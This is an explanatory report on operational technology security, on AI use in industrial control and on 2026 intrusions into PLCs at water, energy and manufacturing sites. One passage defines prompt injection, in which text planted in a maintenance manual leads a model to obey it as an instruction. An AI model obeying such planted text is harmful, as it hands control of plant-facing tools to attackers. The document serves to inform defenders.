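# Why the security risks of operational technology and AI cross industry boundaries

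## What is operational technology, and where does AI enter it?

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as water pumps, circuit breakers, production lines, railway signals and the heating in an office block. Information technology (IT) handles business data such as email, accounts and planning. OT used to run on specialised machines with few outside connections. Then manufacturers began to build it from standard computers and network parts, and companies connected it to their business systems. OT thus acquired many of the weaknesses of IT while keeping its direct effect on the physical world. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places OT in all sixteen sectors that the US government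 classes as critical infrastructure, from dams to food and finance.

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) in OT to forecast demand, predict breakdowns and sometimes adjust equipment, and attackers use it to prepare intrusions. The resulting security problems look much alike in energy, water, manufacturing and transport. Whether one set of rules or tools could deal with all of them depends on what these industries have in common. The most obvious thing they share is the control loop.

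### One loop in three industries

A pumping station fills a water tank above a town. A sensor in the tank measures the water's depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Engineers have given the PLC two set points, so that it starts the pump when the water falls below three metres and stops it when the water passes five. As the level changes, the sensor sends new readings, and the PLC compares each one with the set points. Control engineers call this a closed loop because the output (water in the tank) feeds back into the input (the reading). Such loops run continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

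Staff monitor the process on an operator interface, a screen that shows the water level, the state of the pump and any alarms. They can also use it to change the set points or run the pump by hand. Anyone who gains control of the interface can therefore drain or overfill the tank without changing the PLC's program. And since the staff may be miles from the tank, a false reading on the screen can lead even a competent operator to do the wrong thing.

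The last part is the safety system, a separate controller that brings the process to a safe state when it exceeds set limits. In a small waterworks, this may be a float switch near the rim of the tank that cuts power to the pump regardless of what the PLC commands. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants have more elaborate systems with their own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers traditionally kept safety systems apart from ordinary control so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products link the two or put both in one box, which lets operators see more of what the safety system is doing but gives up some of that separation.

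In a factory oven, the sensor is a thermometer and the PLC moves a gas valve. The oven has to stay close to one temperature, so switching between two limits is too crude, and the PLC typically uses a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) formula instead. If e is the gap between the desired and measured temperatures, the PLC sets the valve to Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the oven by choosing the constants Kp, Ki and Kd. A separate cut-off closes the gas line if the oven overheats.

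Equipment on a railway track detects whether a train occupies the next section, and a controller keeps the signal red while one does. A control centre oversees the individual signals. In the rail system that Stouffer and colleagues use as an example, the central computer collects the status of trains, signals, traction power and ticket machines, and it can stop a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section.

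The parts correspond closely, and the waterworks and the bakery can use the same make of PLC, but the physical processes differ. The tank takes hours to run dry, the oven ruins a batch in minutes, and a wrong green light can kill people almost at once. The meaning of "safe" also varies. A train is usually safe when it stands still, but a town loses its water supply if a pump stops for long enough.

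### How OT differs from office computing

In an office, the first security concern is who can read the data. In OT, integrity and availability usually come before confidentiality, with safety above all three. Stouffer and colleagues write, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible on a laptop, but on an operator interface it could shut out the person trying to stop an overflow.

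Continuous operation matters nearly as much. Restarting is a common fix for an office computer, but restarting a controller halfway through a batch may spoil the batch, and many processes cannot stop and start without losing production. Operators therefore plan outages days or weeks ahead.

The equipment is also old by office standards. Stouffer and colleagues give three to five years as the typical life of an IT component and 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, for OT, so a plant can easily contain controllers from several decades. Old equipment stays in use mostly for economic reasons. Suppliers develop much of the technology for one specific use, and companies extend a working system far more often than they design a new one. As a result, some controllers run operating systems that their suppliers no longer support, or have too little memory for encryption or an error log.

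All this slows down patching, the installation of software corrections that close known security holes. The supplier tests the patch with its control software. The plant's owner then tests it again, preferably on a spare system, and may have to revalidate the whole process before installing the patch at the next planned shutdown. An owner who uses another firm's security software in the meantime may lose the supplier's support, and often there is no other supplier. If a plant shuts down once a year and patches are released at random times, each hole will stay open for an average of six months after its patch is released. Waiting can still be reasonable, since an untested patch might stop the plant and an attack may never come, but this means that prompt patching has drawbacks in OT that it seldom has in an office.

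### The layers, and the AI in them

Engineers commonly draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels, known as the Purdue Model. Readings travel up the stack and commands travel down. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with eight other agencies, assigns typical uses of AI to each level. The table shows these uses and adds the pumping station as an example.

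| Level | What sits there | In the pumping station | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot odd readings or balance loads |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator interface | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Archive of levels and pump hours | Maintenance prediction, advice to operators |
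| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, email | Language models, AI agents, threat detection |

The model supports segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. The most important division is between levels 3 and 4, which separates plant systems from office systems. Real plants are less neatly divided than the model. Remote field sites, for instance, often have their own connection for diagnosis and repair.

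Much of the AI at the lower levels consists of statistical models and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. Infrastructure engineers have used both for years. A waterworks can forecast tomorrow's demand from the weather and the day of the week, and can optimise pumping by letting software choose the cheapest hours. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when readings or traffic differ from a model of normal behaviour. CISA gives a fictional example of maintenance prediction, in which the owner of an industrial generator wants 30 days' warning of failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If that model is wrong in the way the example considers, someone replaces a part too early.

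Language models answer requests in ordinary language, while AI agents plan steps and use tools to carry out a task with limited supervision. Both mostly belong to levels 4 and 5 in this scheme and work on data exported from the plant. CISA lists risks ranging from bad training data to false alarms, and advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Some plants have begun using language models on site, though. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) describe an assistant that the manufacturer GE Vernova installed in two gas power plants to help staff trace how the control logic fits together. It runs on local computers because site rules keep operating data from leaving. In one version, a model reconstructed the logic from printed diagrams, and in another, an agent planned its own searches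 using eight predefined operations. The model does much less in the version that went into service. Fixed software reads the official export of the control logic and retrieves the evidence. The language model explains the result, and it helps interpret a request only when the normal method fails. Fu and Gabriel chose this division because a wrong account of what caused a fault can mislead the people responding to it.

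Other researchers let models issue commands. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents controlled a modular production system through a digital twin, a software replica kept in sync with the equipment, and extra training made their commands more accurate. The experiment tested feasibility, not years of unattended service. The taxonomy in *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) includes agents that schedule production and optimise process settings, with or without a human decision in between. A model can also set the three constants of a conventional PID controller, whose formula then makes the rapid adjustments. In a water-tank experiment cited in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), a language model did much better at this tuning than at controlling the tank directly.

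RCR Wireless (2026) reports a survey by Cisco and Sapio Research of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 21 industrial sectors. Of their organisations, 61% run AI in live operations, and 20% consider their deployments mature and fully scaled. Cisco sells the networks that such AI needs, so it has a commercial interest in adoption. "Live operations" can include both a camera that finds scratched parts and a model that moves a valve. The second kind matters far more for security, so it is useful to ask how many people or fixed checks stand between an AI's output and an actuator. NIST began to revise its OT guide in January 2026, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI and anomaly detection.

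The risk from attackers who use AI is separate from the risk of AI inside a plant, and proof of one is not proof of the other. AI can make attackers faster or more skilled, which can threaten even a waterworks that has never bought an AI product. Attacks on AI itself are a danger only where someone has installed it. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, such as a maintenance manual, so that the model follows the text as an instruction. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, adds tampering with the data or model before the operator receives it. AI can also fail without an attacker. A new pump or a dry summer can be enough to cause model drift, the loss of accuracy as the real process moves away from the data on which a model was trained. Defenders use AI as well, and the draft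 profile that NIST published in December 2025 has separate parts for securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting attacks that use it.

### Four ways a problem crosses sectors

People who call a security problem "cross-sector" may mean any of four things.

A *repeated weakness* is the same flaw present independently at many sites in different sectors. For example, a dairy and a waterworks might both leave the factory password on their PLCs, even though the PLCs come from different makers and the two organisations have no dealings with each other. To establish a repeated weakness, researchers have to examine many sites in several sectors and report how many have the flaw. The remedy has to reach either every site or the manufacturers, who could stop shipping products with a known password.

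A *reusable attack* is a tool or skill that works in more than one sector with little change. For example, an intruder might get past the remote-access software at a brewery, then use the same method to get into a tram depot a month later. To show that an attack is reusable, we need evidence that the same method worked in two sectors and some measure of what the attacker had to change. Counting flaws is not enough, because a flaw can exist everywhere and still require new work at each site. An attacker can stop a brewery's pumps without knowing anything about brewing, but would need to know a lot about it to spoil the beer without anyone noticing. A quick warning is very useful against a reusable attack, since the brewery could have given the tram depot up to a month to prepare.

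In a *common-mode failure*, one fault in a shared component or supplier disables many users at once. For example, a faulty software update could disable the operator interfaces at a bakery, a port and a district heating plant on the same night, without any attacker being involved. The term comes from reliability engineering. Fraunhofer's glossary entry *Common Cause Failure* quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which calls a failure common *cause* when a single event makes several systems fail, and common *mode* when they also fail in the same manner. For infrastructure, the entry adds that the failures occur in the same area, as in a hurricane. Shared software can cause such failures across any distance, and Thapa and colleagues extend the idea to AI, where one compromised model or update channel could affect every operator that relies on it. An investigator would want to know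 which operators depend on the same components or suppliers, and whether the failures began together. Staged updates, a second supplier or manual fallback (running the process by hand or with simple local controls) would all limit the damage.

A *cascade* is a failure in one sector that causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, a substation trips, the pumping station loses power, the tank runs dry, and a chemical works shuts down because it has no cooling water. This can happen even if the computers at the pumping station and the chemical works have no flaws, so the remedy is reserve tanks and standby generators rather than software patches. Little (2002), in *Controlling Cascading Failure*, argues that how far a cascade spreads depends on how tightly the systems are coupled and on countermeasures such as spare capacity. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity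 and information infrastructures* (2008) distinguishes cascades from escalating failures, in which trouble in one system worsens or prolongs an independent failure in another, as when a telephone outage delays the crew repairing a substation. To show that a cascade occurred, an investigator needs the order of events and a good reason to believe that the second system would have kept working if the first had. Such evidence is scarce for AI. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 bear on new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 on the spread of failures between systems.

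One event can belong under two of these headings, because a common-mode failure at several power companies could start a cascade into water and transport. But the remedies can work against each other. If every dairy and waterworks replaced its badly configured PLC with the same well-protected model, the repeated weakness would shrink, but the exposure to a common-mode failure would grow. According to Little, variety among the parts of a system makes it less efficient but also less vulnerable to the failure of any single point. A regulator told only that five sectors have "the same problem" cannot tell whether to ask for more uniformity or less.

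## Why does the same weakness appear in waterworks, factories and power plants?

A PLC leaves the factory without a program, and an engineer loads one to make it control a pump or an oven. Manufacturers such as Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric can therefore sell the same model to a dairy, a refinery and a town. The small Rockwell controllers that intruders disabled at US water utilities in July 2026 are also common in food factories, chemical works and oil and gas plants, according to Water Technology's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning*. A flaw in such a model, or a protection that customers tend to leave switched off, appears in all these industries.

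Small operators often hire a system integrator, a contractor that chooses the controllers, programs them and connects them to a network. An integrator with twenty customers has good reason to build all twenty installations alike, so that its staff have only one design to maintain. If that design leaves a controller open to the internet, all twenty customers have the same weakness, and they may be in different industries.

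### Orders that anyone can send

A protocol is the agreed form in which devices exchange messages. Modbus, introduced by the American manufacturer Modicon in 1979, is among the oldest industrial protocols still in wide use. A Modbus message contains the number of the receiving device, the operation (read or write), the place in memory, and any value to be written. Suppose the PLC at the pumping station receives a message to raise its upper set point from five metres to nine. The PLC checks that the message is well formed and stores the new value. Engineers call Modbus unauthenticated because the PLC cannot check who sent the message, as the format has no field for a password or a signature.

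This was a reasonable design in 1979. The messages ran along a cable inside the plant, and anyone who could touch it had already got past the fence. The fence no longer protected the messages once companies connected their plants to outside networks. Authenticated versions of several industrial protocols now exist, but the devices at both ends have to support them, and one old controller can keep a whole site on the older version. Someone also has to issue digital credentials to every device and renew them on time, or a pump may stop because a certificate has expired.

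Very different industries use unauthenticated protocols such as Modbus. For Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, researchers searched the internet for Modbus devices and found 179 that were probably industrial. One belonged to a national railway and two to national power grids, one in Asia and one in Europe. These three devices show that Modbus is used in transport and energy, but not how common it is in either. Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026), a summary of a study by the security-ratings company Bitsight, gives a better idea of scale. About half of the industrial devices that Bitsight finds exposed to the internet use either Modbus or Niagara Fox, a protocol common in building automation.

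### Shared software and shared omissions

A plant that buys equipment from two manufacturers may get the same flaw from both, because both may use the same third-party software. In 2020, the Israeli security firm JSOF disclosed Ripple20, a set of 19 flaws in a networking component from Treck, a small American supplier. Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation had built the component into industrial products, and Baxter into medical ones. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported 15 flaws in control software from the German company CODESYS, which Microsoft said worked with about 1,000 types of device from more than 500 manufacturers.

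The owner of an affected machine may never have heard of Treck or CODESYS. A fix has to pass from the component's developer to the machine's manufacturer before the plant can begin testing it. But these flaws are not always easy to exploit. An intruder needed a valid login to exploit the ones in CODESYS, whereas an unauthenticated protocol requires no login.

Manufacturers can also arrive at the same weakness separately. In OT:ICEFALL (2022), the security company Forescout described 56 flaws in products from ten manufacturers. It called the products "insecure by design" because the designers had mostly left protections out. Some protocols had no authentication, some passwords were poorly protected, and some controllers accepted new internal software without checking where it came from. About three quarters of the affected product families had passed some form of security certification, so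 buyers could not have relied on certification to avoid these flaws. Forescout showed that the weakness was common in industrial equipment, but it did not count the plants in each sector where an intruder could reach that equipment.

### Siemens controllers in six sectors

On 19 August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four other agencies warned that intruders were probing one family of controllers, the Siemens S7 series, across much of the economy. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), lists six sectors as the most targeted: critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities, which include shops, hotels and stadiums. It adds that defence manufacturers use the same controllers and could become targets too. The affected models range from the old S7-200 to the S7-1500,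 including versions of the S7-1500 that serve as safety controllers.

The intruders used public search services that catalogue internet-connected equipment to find controllers with outdated software or weak protection, including some with default passwords or none. Their scripts could read and alter a controller's memory, settings and program while appearing to be ordinary monitoring software. The agencies observed the intruders reading and writing data on controllers, but do not report that any plant stopped as a result.

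The agencies judge that the activity was "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance", meant to refine the intruders' techniques against particular controller models and to learn how individual sites worked so that they could disrupt them later. Learning how a site works takes effort even when the controllers are identical, because a memory location that holds a water level at one site may hold an oven temperature at another. An intruder who wants a particular effect has to find out which. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, quotes Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security-testing company Frenos, who called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and thought the second half would take little effort. The agencies did not attribute the activity to any country or group.

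The intruders had AI write their scripts from public information about the controllers. According to the NSA, this is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools. The agencies do not explain how they determined that AI wrote the scripts, and they give no figures for the time saved or the share of scripts that worked. Their account is good evidence that attackers now use AI against industrial controllers, but controlled tests are a better guide to how much it helps them. Breaking into a controller that is open to the internet and still has its factory password never required much expertise. AI should make more difference where an intruder has to exploit a known software flaw or adapt a tool from one controller model to another.

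The agencies also warn that owners who work with integrators or other service providers "may not realize that their systems are exposed". Proctor went further, telling Greig that most PLC users do not know they are exposed, because an outside supplier caused the exposure. The agencies give no proportion, so "most" is Proctor's own estimate. Even if his estimate is too high, official warnings will have difficulty getting through to the owners who are unaware, since an owner who believes nothing is connected will assume the warning is for someone else.

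### From slogans to altered programs

Other intruders had already gone beyond reconnaissance. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which seven agencies issued in April and updated on 22 July, describes a group that has disrupted PLCs at American organisations since at least March. Its targets include local governments, water systems and energy companies. The agencies think the group stepped up its attacks because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

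They compare the campaign with one that began in November 2023. CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, broke into at least 75 devices from Unitronics, an Israeli company that makes small PLCs with a built-in operator screen. The best-known victim was the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attackers put anti-Israeli slogans on screens and replaced the working program on some controllers with their own. Many of the devices were connected to the internet with the default password or no password. CyberAv3ngers had picked the manufacturer for political reasons, and the victims came from several sectors and had little in common except that they used its devices.

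By 2026 the attackers no longer depended on one brand. They installed the manufacturers' own programming software on rented servers and connected to badly configured PLCs from Rockwell, Schneider and Siemens, much as a visiting engineer would. They copied the programs, then altered or deleted parts of them and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting staff. At one site, the altered program still ran the equipment downstream but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. A separate safety device, such as the float switch in the water tank, would still have worked. The FBI and its partners write that the campaign disrupted operations and caused financial loss in "a few cases".

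ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research published on 30 November by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team. Unit 42 attributes the activity to CyberAv3ngers and counts more than 65 machines that the group used, with targets in the American water and British energy sectors. From March to June 2026, one server gained the ability to handle another family of industrial equipment every month. That server is also on the FBI's list of addresses that the attackers used, so Unit 42 and the FBI are evidently describing overlapping activity.

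That server also illustrates the difference between a repeated weakness and a reusable attack. Every brand had the same weakness, a controller that strangers could reach, but the attack still needed new software and some preparation for each one. A month or so per brand is little time for a group with government backing.

### The water utility intrusions of July 2026

*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) describes how a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, came to work on a Monday and found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. State officials said attackers had targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. In Plymouth, mobile communications failed at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, according to *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026).

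The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, explains the method in general terms. The intruders reached two older series of Rockwell controllers over the internet, changed their network addresses and set new passwords. The utilities' computers could then no longer find the controllers, and staff could not log in to repair them. In some cases the owners had never used the password function, and the intruders had to switch it on first.

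Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes and make the water unsafe to drink. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The damage at each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could take over by hand. According to Cyware's *Coordinated Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), the intruders needed no software flaw, since anyone could reach the controllers from the public internet and their protocols do not authenticate. Patches would have closed some of the holes in the Siemens controllers, but would therefore have done little to stop these intrusions.

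Press reports give several figures for the scale of the attacks. According to the FBI and EPA, utilities in at least seven states reported incidents between 27 and 30 July. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* bases its higher figure on unnamed sources. That figure may well be right, since it is later, but the federal notices do not confirm it. CISA guidance published on 21 August put the number of targets in the water sector in July at "over 100 internet-exposed systems", as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. Some headlines turned these into 100 water utilities, but one utility can have many exposed systems, and there is no official total for utilities.

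It is also uncertain who carried out the attacks. The FBI and EPA refer only to "malicious cyber actors", while CBS News reports that officials suspect hackers backed by Iran. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* points out that CISA's figure does not show that the same attacker was behind every incident.

On 9 December the industrial security company Dragos released research showing that hacks which had looked for several months like a water-sector problem were more widespread. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that the hackers reached thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, in oil and gas and manufacturing as well as water. Dragos found two waves of attacks in July, in which the hackers locked out operators and quietly altered machine settings. American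 water utilities may have attracted attention first because residents notice quickly when their taps run dry. Factory operators might take much longer to notice a few changed settings, and they have less reason to tell anyone.

The water cases also suggest that a repeated weakness can have a common origin. The FBI and EPA noticed that outside companies had set up similar network arrangements for several victims, which could let an intruder repeat one success at customer after customer. This is not a common-mode failure, because the intruder still has to break into each site separately. But an integrator could fix many sites by correcting its standard design and going back to its old customers.

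### What an internet scan can count

Companies such as Censys look for exposed equipment by sending a harmless message to internet addresses around the world and recording the replies. Many controllers reply with their manufacturer and model. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of about 134,000 addresses with exposed industrial control equipment in early 2026, up from about 129,000 in 2024. The United States has more than 40,000 of them, roughly as many as all of Europe. Bitsight, which monitors 15 industrial protocols, found about 170,000 devices a month in 2025, according to Positive Technologies. That was fewer than the 200,000 it had projected, but Bitsight's own account of the study, *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), still says that risk is growing while the counts stay flat.

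For Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026), the company counted the exposed equipment of the three manufacturers that Iranian-affiliated attackers had targeted.

| Equipment | Exposed addresses, 30 July 2026 | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell, controllers and related devices | 4,148 | United States, 71% |
| Siemens S7-1200 controllers | 4,117 | Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria, 86% |
| Schneider Electric, all products | 2,072 | Turkey and Australia, 55.5% |

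Fewer than 600 of the exposed S7-1200 controllers are outside those four European countries, so fewer than 600 can be in the United States. The August warning also covers other Siemens models, but it probably concerned far fewer exposed controllers than the brand's popularity suggests. The figures also don't indicate market share, because a manufacturer whose customers keep their controllers behind firewalls will hardly appear in them.

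Published counts of the same Rockwell devices differ by a factor of two and a half. Cheek, a researcher at Flare, which sells exposure monitoring, explains that this is because one site may occupy several addresses. In a sample of 434 American addresses, Cheek merged those that were numerically close and looked like parts of one installation, which left 285 groups. At that ratio, the 2,945 Rockwell addresses that Censys found in the United States would represent about 1,900 installations. This correction is rough because the sample was not random, and two small utilities that bought their mobile connections on the same day could look like one site.

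More than a third of the addresses belonged to mobile modems with a controller behind them. An engineer who secures only the controller may leave the modem open. Other addresses were decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In Flare's own data, 42 supposed controllers had the same invented serial number and ran on rented cloud servers. Some real controllers are missing from the counts because they use an older protocol that the usual scans do not cover.

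The number of exposed controllers found also depends on when the scan is done. Flare found 1,512 Rockwell controllers in a single collection and 2,810 over a month. The devices had not moved to new addresses, so their connections must have been dropping out and coming back. This makes it hard to tell whether warnings work. Censys found 3,891 exposed Rockwell addresses in the United States in April 2026 and 2,945 at the end of July, a fall of about 24%. Owners may have taken controllers offline after the April advisory, or some connections may have been down on the second date. Cheek concludes that two snapshots are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

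An exposed controller has not necessarily been compromised. A passive count of this kind records that a device responded and how it identified itself. It does not show whether the device has a good password, whether anyone has broken in, or whether it runs a town's only well or just a fountain.

Scans for exposed devices seldom identify the industry. Censys' 2024 *Research Report* explains that the basic control protocols carry little information about their surroundings, whereas operator interfaces often display a place name or other clue. Over half of the roughly 40,000 exposed devices it found in the United States used protocols for building controls such as heating and ventilation. Only about 18,000 were more likely to run industrial equipment. The large totals in the press therefore include many office blocks, and no published count reliably divides the rest among water, energy and manufacturing.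 The evidence that the weakness recurs across sectors comes mainly from incidents and government warnings. The scans show that many devices are exposed, but not which industry is worst.

After three years of warnings, most of the Unitronics devices that were exposed in 2025 are probably still exposed, even though attackers have moved from displaying slogans to altering programs and from targeting one brand to several. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* reports that the number of exposed Unitronics devices fell by only 2.8% between June 2025 and March 2026. Exposure of Orpak SiteOmat, a fuel station management product, fell by 30.9% over the same period, so improvement is possible. Europe's share of all exposed equipment also fell, from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026. New European security rules may have contributed, though Censys says its data cannot establish the cause.

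Mobile connections are one reason for the slow progress. Pump houses, wells and substations are often remote and unstaffed, so a mobile modem may be the cheapest or only way to connect them. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, reports that many of the controllers attacked in July were connected directly to such modems, without a firewall. CISA had warned that operators, vendors or integrators may have installed modems that appear in no inventory and that routine scans miss. This can happen even at utilities with mature security programmes.

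About 70% of the exposed equipment that Censys finds worldwide is on consumer and mobile networks. The public register of internet addresses usually lists the telephone company for this equipment. A researcher who discovers an open controller can write to that company, but the company has no authority over the controller, and the utility that has this authority may never hear of the problem.

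## How do intruders get from business networks to machinery?

Most plants do not connect their controllers directly to the internet, but place them behind an office network that is itself behind a firewall. Intruders still reach the controllers, usually through connections that the plant's owner built for ordinary business reasons, which are much the same in every industry.

### Why plants opened their networks

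The oldest reason for connecting business networks to machinery is production data. A bakery's managers need to know how many loaves came off the line before they can order flour and send invoices, and a water company uses its pump hours to plan repairs. The figures are in an archive at level 3, but the people who need them work at level 4, so the firewall has to let a business computer query the archive. The data only needs to flow outwards, but an ordinary network connection carries messages both ways, so an intruder on the business computer can use the same opening to send something in.

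Remote maintenance creates a wider opening because the outsider has to change things as well as read them. Few plants employ someone who can repair a turbine controller, and the manufacturer cannot station an engineer near every customer, so the engineer logs in through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that makes a distant computer part of the plant's network. Many plants add a jump host, a computer that visitors must log in to before going further. Both are security measures, but anyone with the engineer's password can get through them, and a supplier with fifty customers may hold passwords for fifty plants. Dragos' *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines* reports that service providers, including some that manage security, had introduced entry points into victims' networks.

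Cloud analysis adds a third connection. A company that sells maintenance prediction wants readings from all its customers' machines, since a model can learn more from a thousand pumps than from one. An intruder who breaks into a service that only receives readings can learn about the plant but cannot control its machinery. If the service can also update software or adjust settings on site, the intruder can use its account to reach the machinery.

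Staff shortages make all three connections harder to give up. One technician with a laptop can look after a dozen wells that would take days to visit. Companies also lose the people who could run the equipment without the network. Colonial Pipeline's chief executive said in 2021 that most of the workers who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had retired or died, according to BIC Magazine.

### From a password to an engineering workstation

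Most OT incidents begin outside the OT network, according to Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026). Intruders often start with an edge device, such as a firewall or VPN gateway, which has to accept connections from the internet. They log in with a stolen password or exploit a flaw in the device. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, stops most uses of a stolen password. It may not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw in the gateway's software, and owners have little time to fix such flaws. A briefing by Dragos (2026) describes a group that exploited flaws in VPN products from the software company Ivanti within 48 hours of the flaws being disclosed.

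Once inside, the intruder looks for more powerful accounts. Most business networks have a domain controller, a server that checks everyone's password and can install software on every computer. An administrator's account on that server gives control of nearly the whole office network. It may also give control of part of the plant if the plant's computers rely on the same server or staff use the same password on both networks. The firewall between levels 3 and 4 then does little to stop the intruder, who passes through it as a legitimate user.

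The most useful computer for an intruder on the machinery's network is the engineering workstation, where engineers write PLC programs and load them onto the controllers. It already has the programming software and permission to contact the controllers, so an intruder who takes it over may not have to break into any PLC. It also holds information about the process, such as the temperature at which an alarm sounds. Dragos' *Launched* (2026), the announcement of the company's annual report, describes a group that steals alarm data and configuration files.

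Different groups can carry out different stages of an intrusion. Dragos says it watched a group that specialises in breaking in hand its access to another that specialises in industrial systems. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes a May 2025 case in which attackers entered an American utility through its mobile device management software and reused stolen logins inside. Investigators could not tell whether the attackers had moved towards OT, because the neighbouring networks lacked the necessary records.

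Even good records can be hard to interpret, because an intruder copying a controller's settings looks like an engineer troubleshooting. In 56% of Dragos' penetration tests (mock attacks authorised by the owner), the testers misused the computers' own administrative tools without setting off an alert.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

During frost and snowstorms on 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat homes. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, covered all the targets except the smaller heat and power plant in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* in January 2026. It covered that plant in August in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

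| Target | Way in | Damage | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Firewall with a VPN open to the internet and no second login factor | Remote-control equipment, some operator interfaces, protection relays in two cases | Electricity generation |
| Large heat plant, nearly 500,000 customers | Same make of firewall, no second factor | Some files, before security software halted the attack; attempts on server disks | Heat and electricity |
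| Smaller heat plant, about 50,000 residents | A wind farm, then a grid operator's private mobile network | Turbine and water treatment stopped; network equipment reset | Heat and electricity for customers |
| Manufacturer | Firewall whose stolen settings criminals had published | Attack on computer files, extent not reported | Not reported |

Every farm had a firewall from the American company Fortinet that doubled as its VPN gateway. Some of these devices had contained serious software flaws, in some cases for long periods. The attackers later reset the firewalls and erased the records, so CERT Polska cannot tell whether they used flaws or passwords at each farm. It adds that companies in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. If they did so here, one stolen password could have given access to many farms.

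The attackers then attacked the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These usually have no staff on site, and the grid operator monitors and controls them through a remote terminal unit (RTU). Many of the RTUs and other devices still had default logins. The attackers corrupted the internal software of some RTUs and deleted the files on others. Some models could check that new software came from the manufacturer, but nobody had switched the check on, and a known flaw would have let the attackers bypass it anyway. They also wiped some of the operator interfaces, but not those with a different administrator password, which they failed to guess.

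The farms kept generating electricity because the attackers had mainly damaged remote-control equipment, so grid operators lost contact with the farms but still received their power. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. This is hard to reconcile with a minister's statement, quoted in The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska gives a similar figure, but for the number of customers who get heat from the large plant.

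The attack on that plant followed the usual sequence closely. Suspicious activity began in March 2025, and by July someone had copied the plant's entire database of accounts. These intruders took a particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software that oversees a whole site. CERT Polska could not confirm whether the intruders who entered late in the year were the same people. The later intruders used VPN accounts that did not require a second factor. Some of these accounts had a stored login for the jump host, so the intruders could reach it without another password.

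On 29 December the attackers used the domain controller to distribute a wiper, a program that destroys files. Antivirus software did not detect it. A second security product, which monitored decoy files for changes, stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried a slightly different version the same day, but it also failed.

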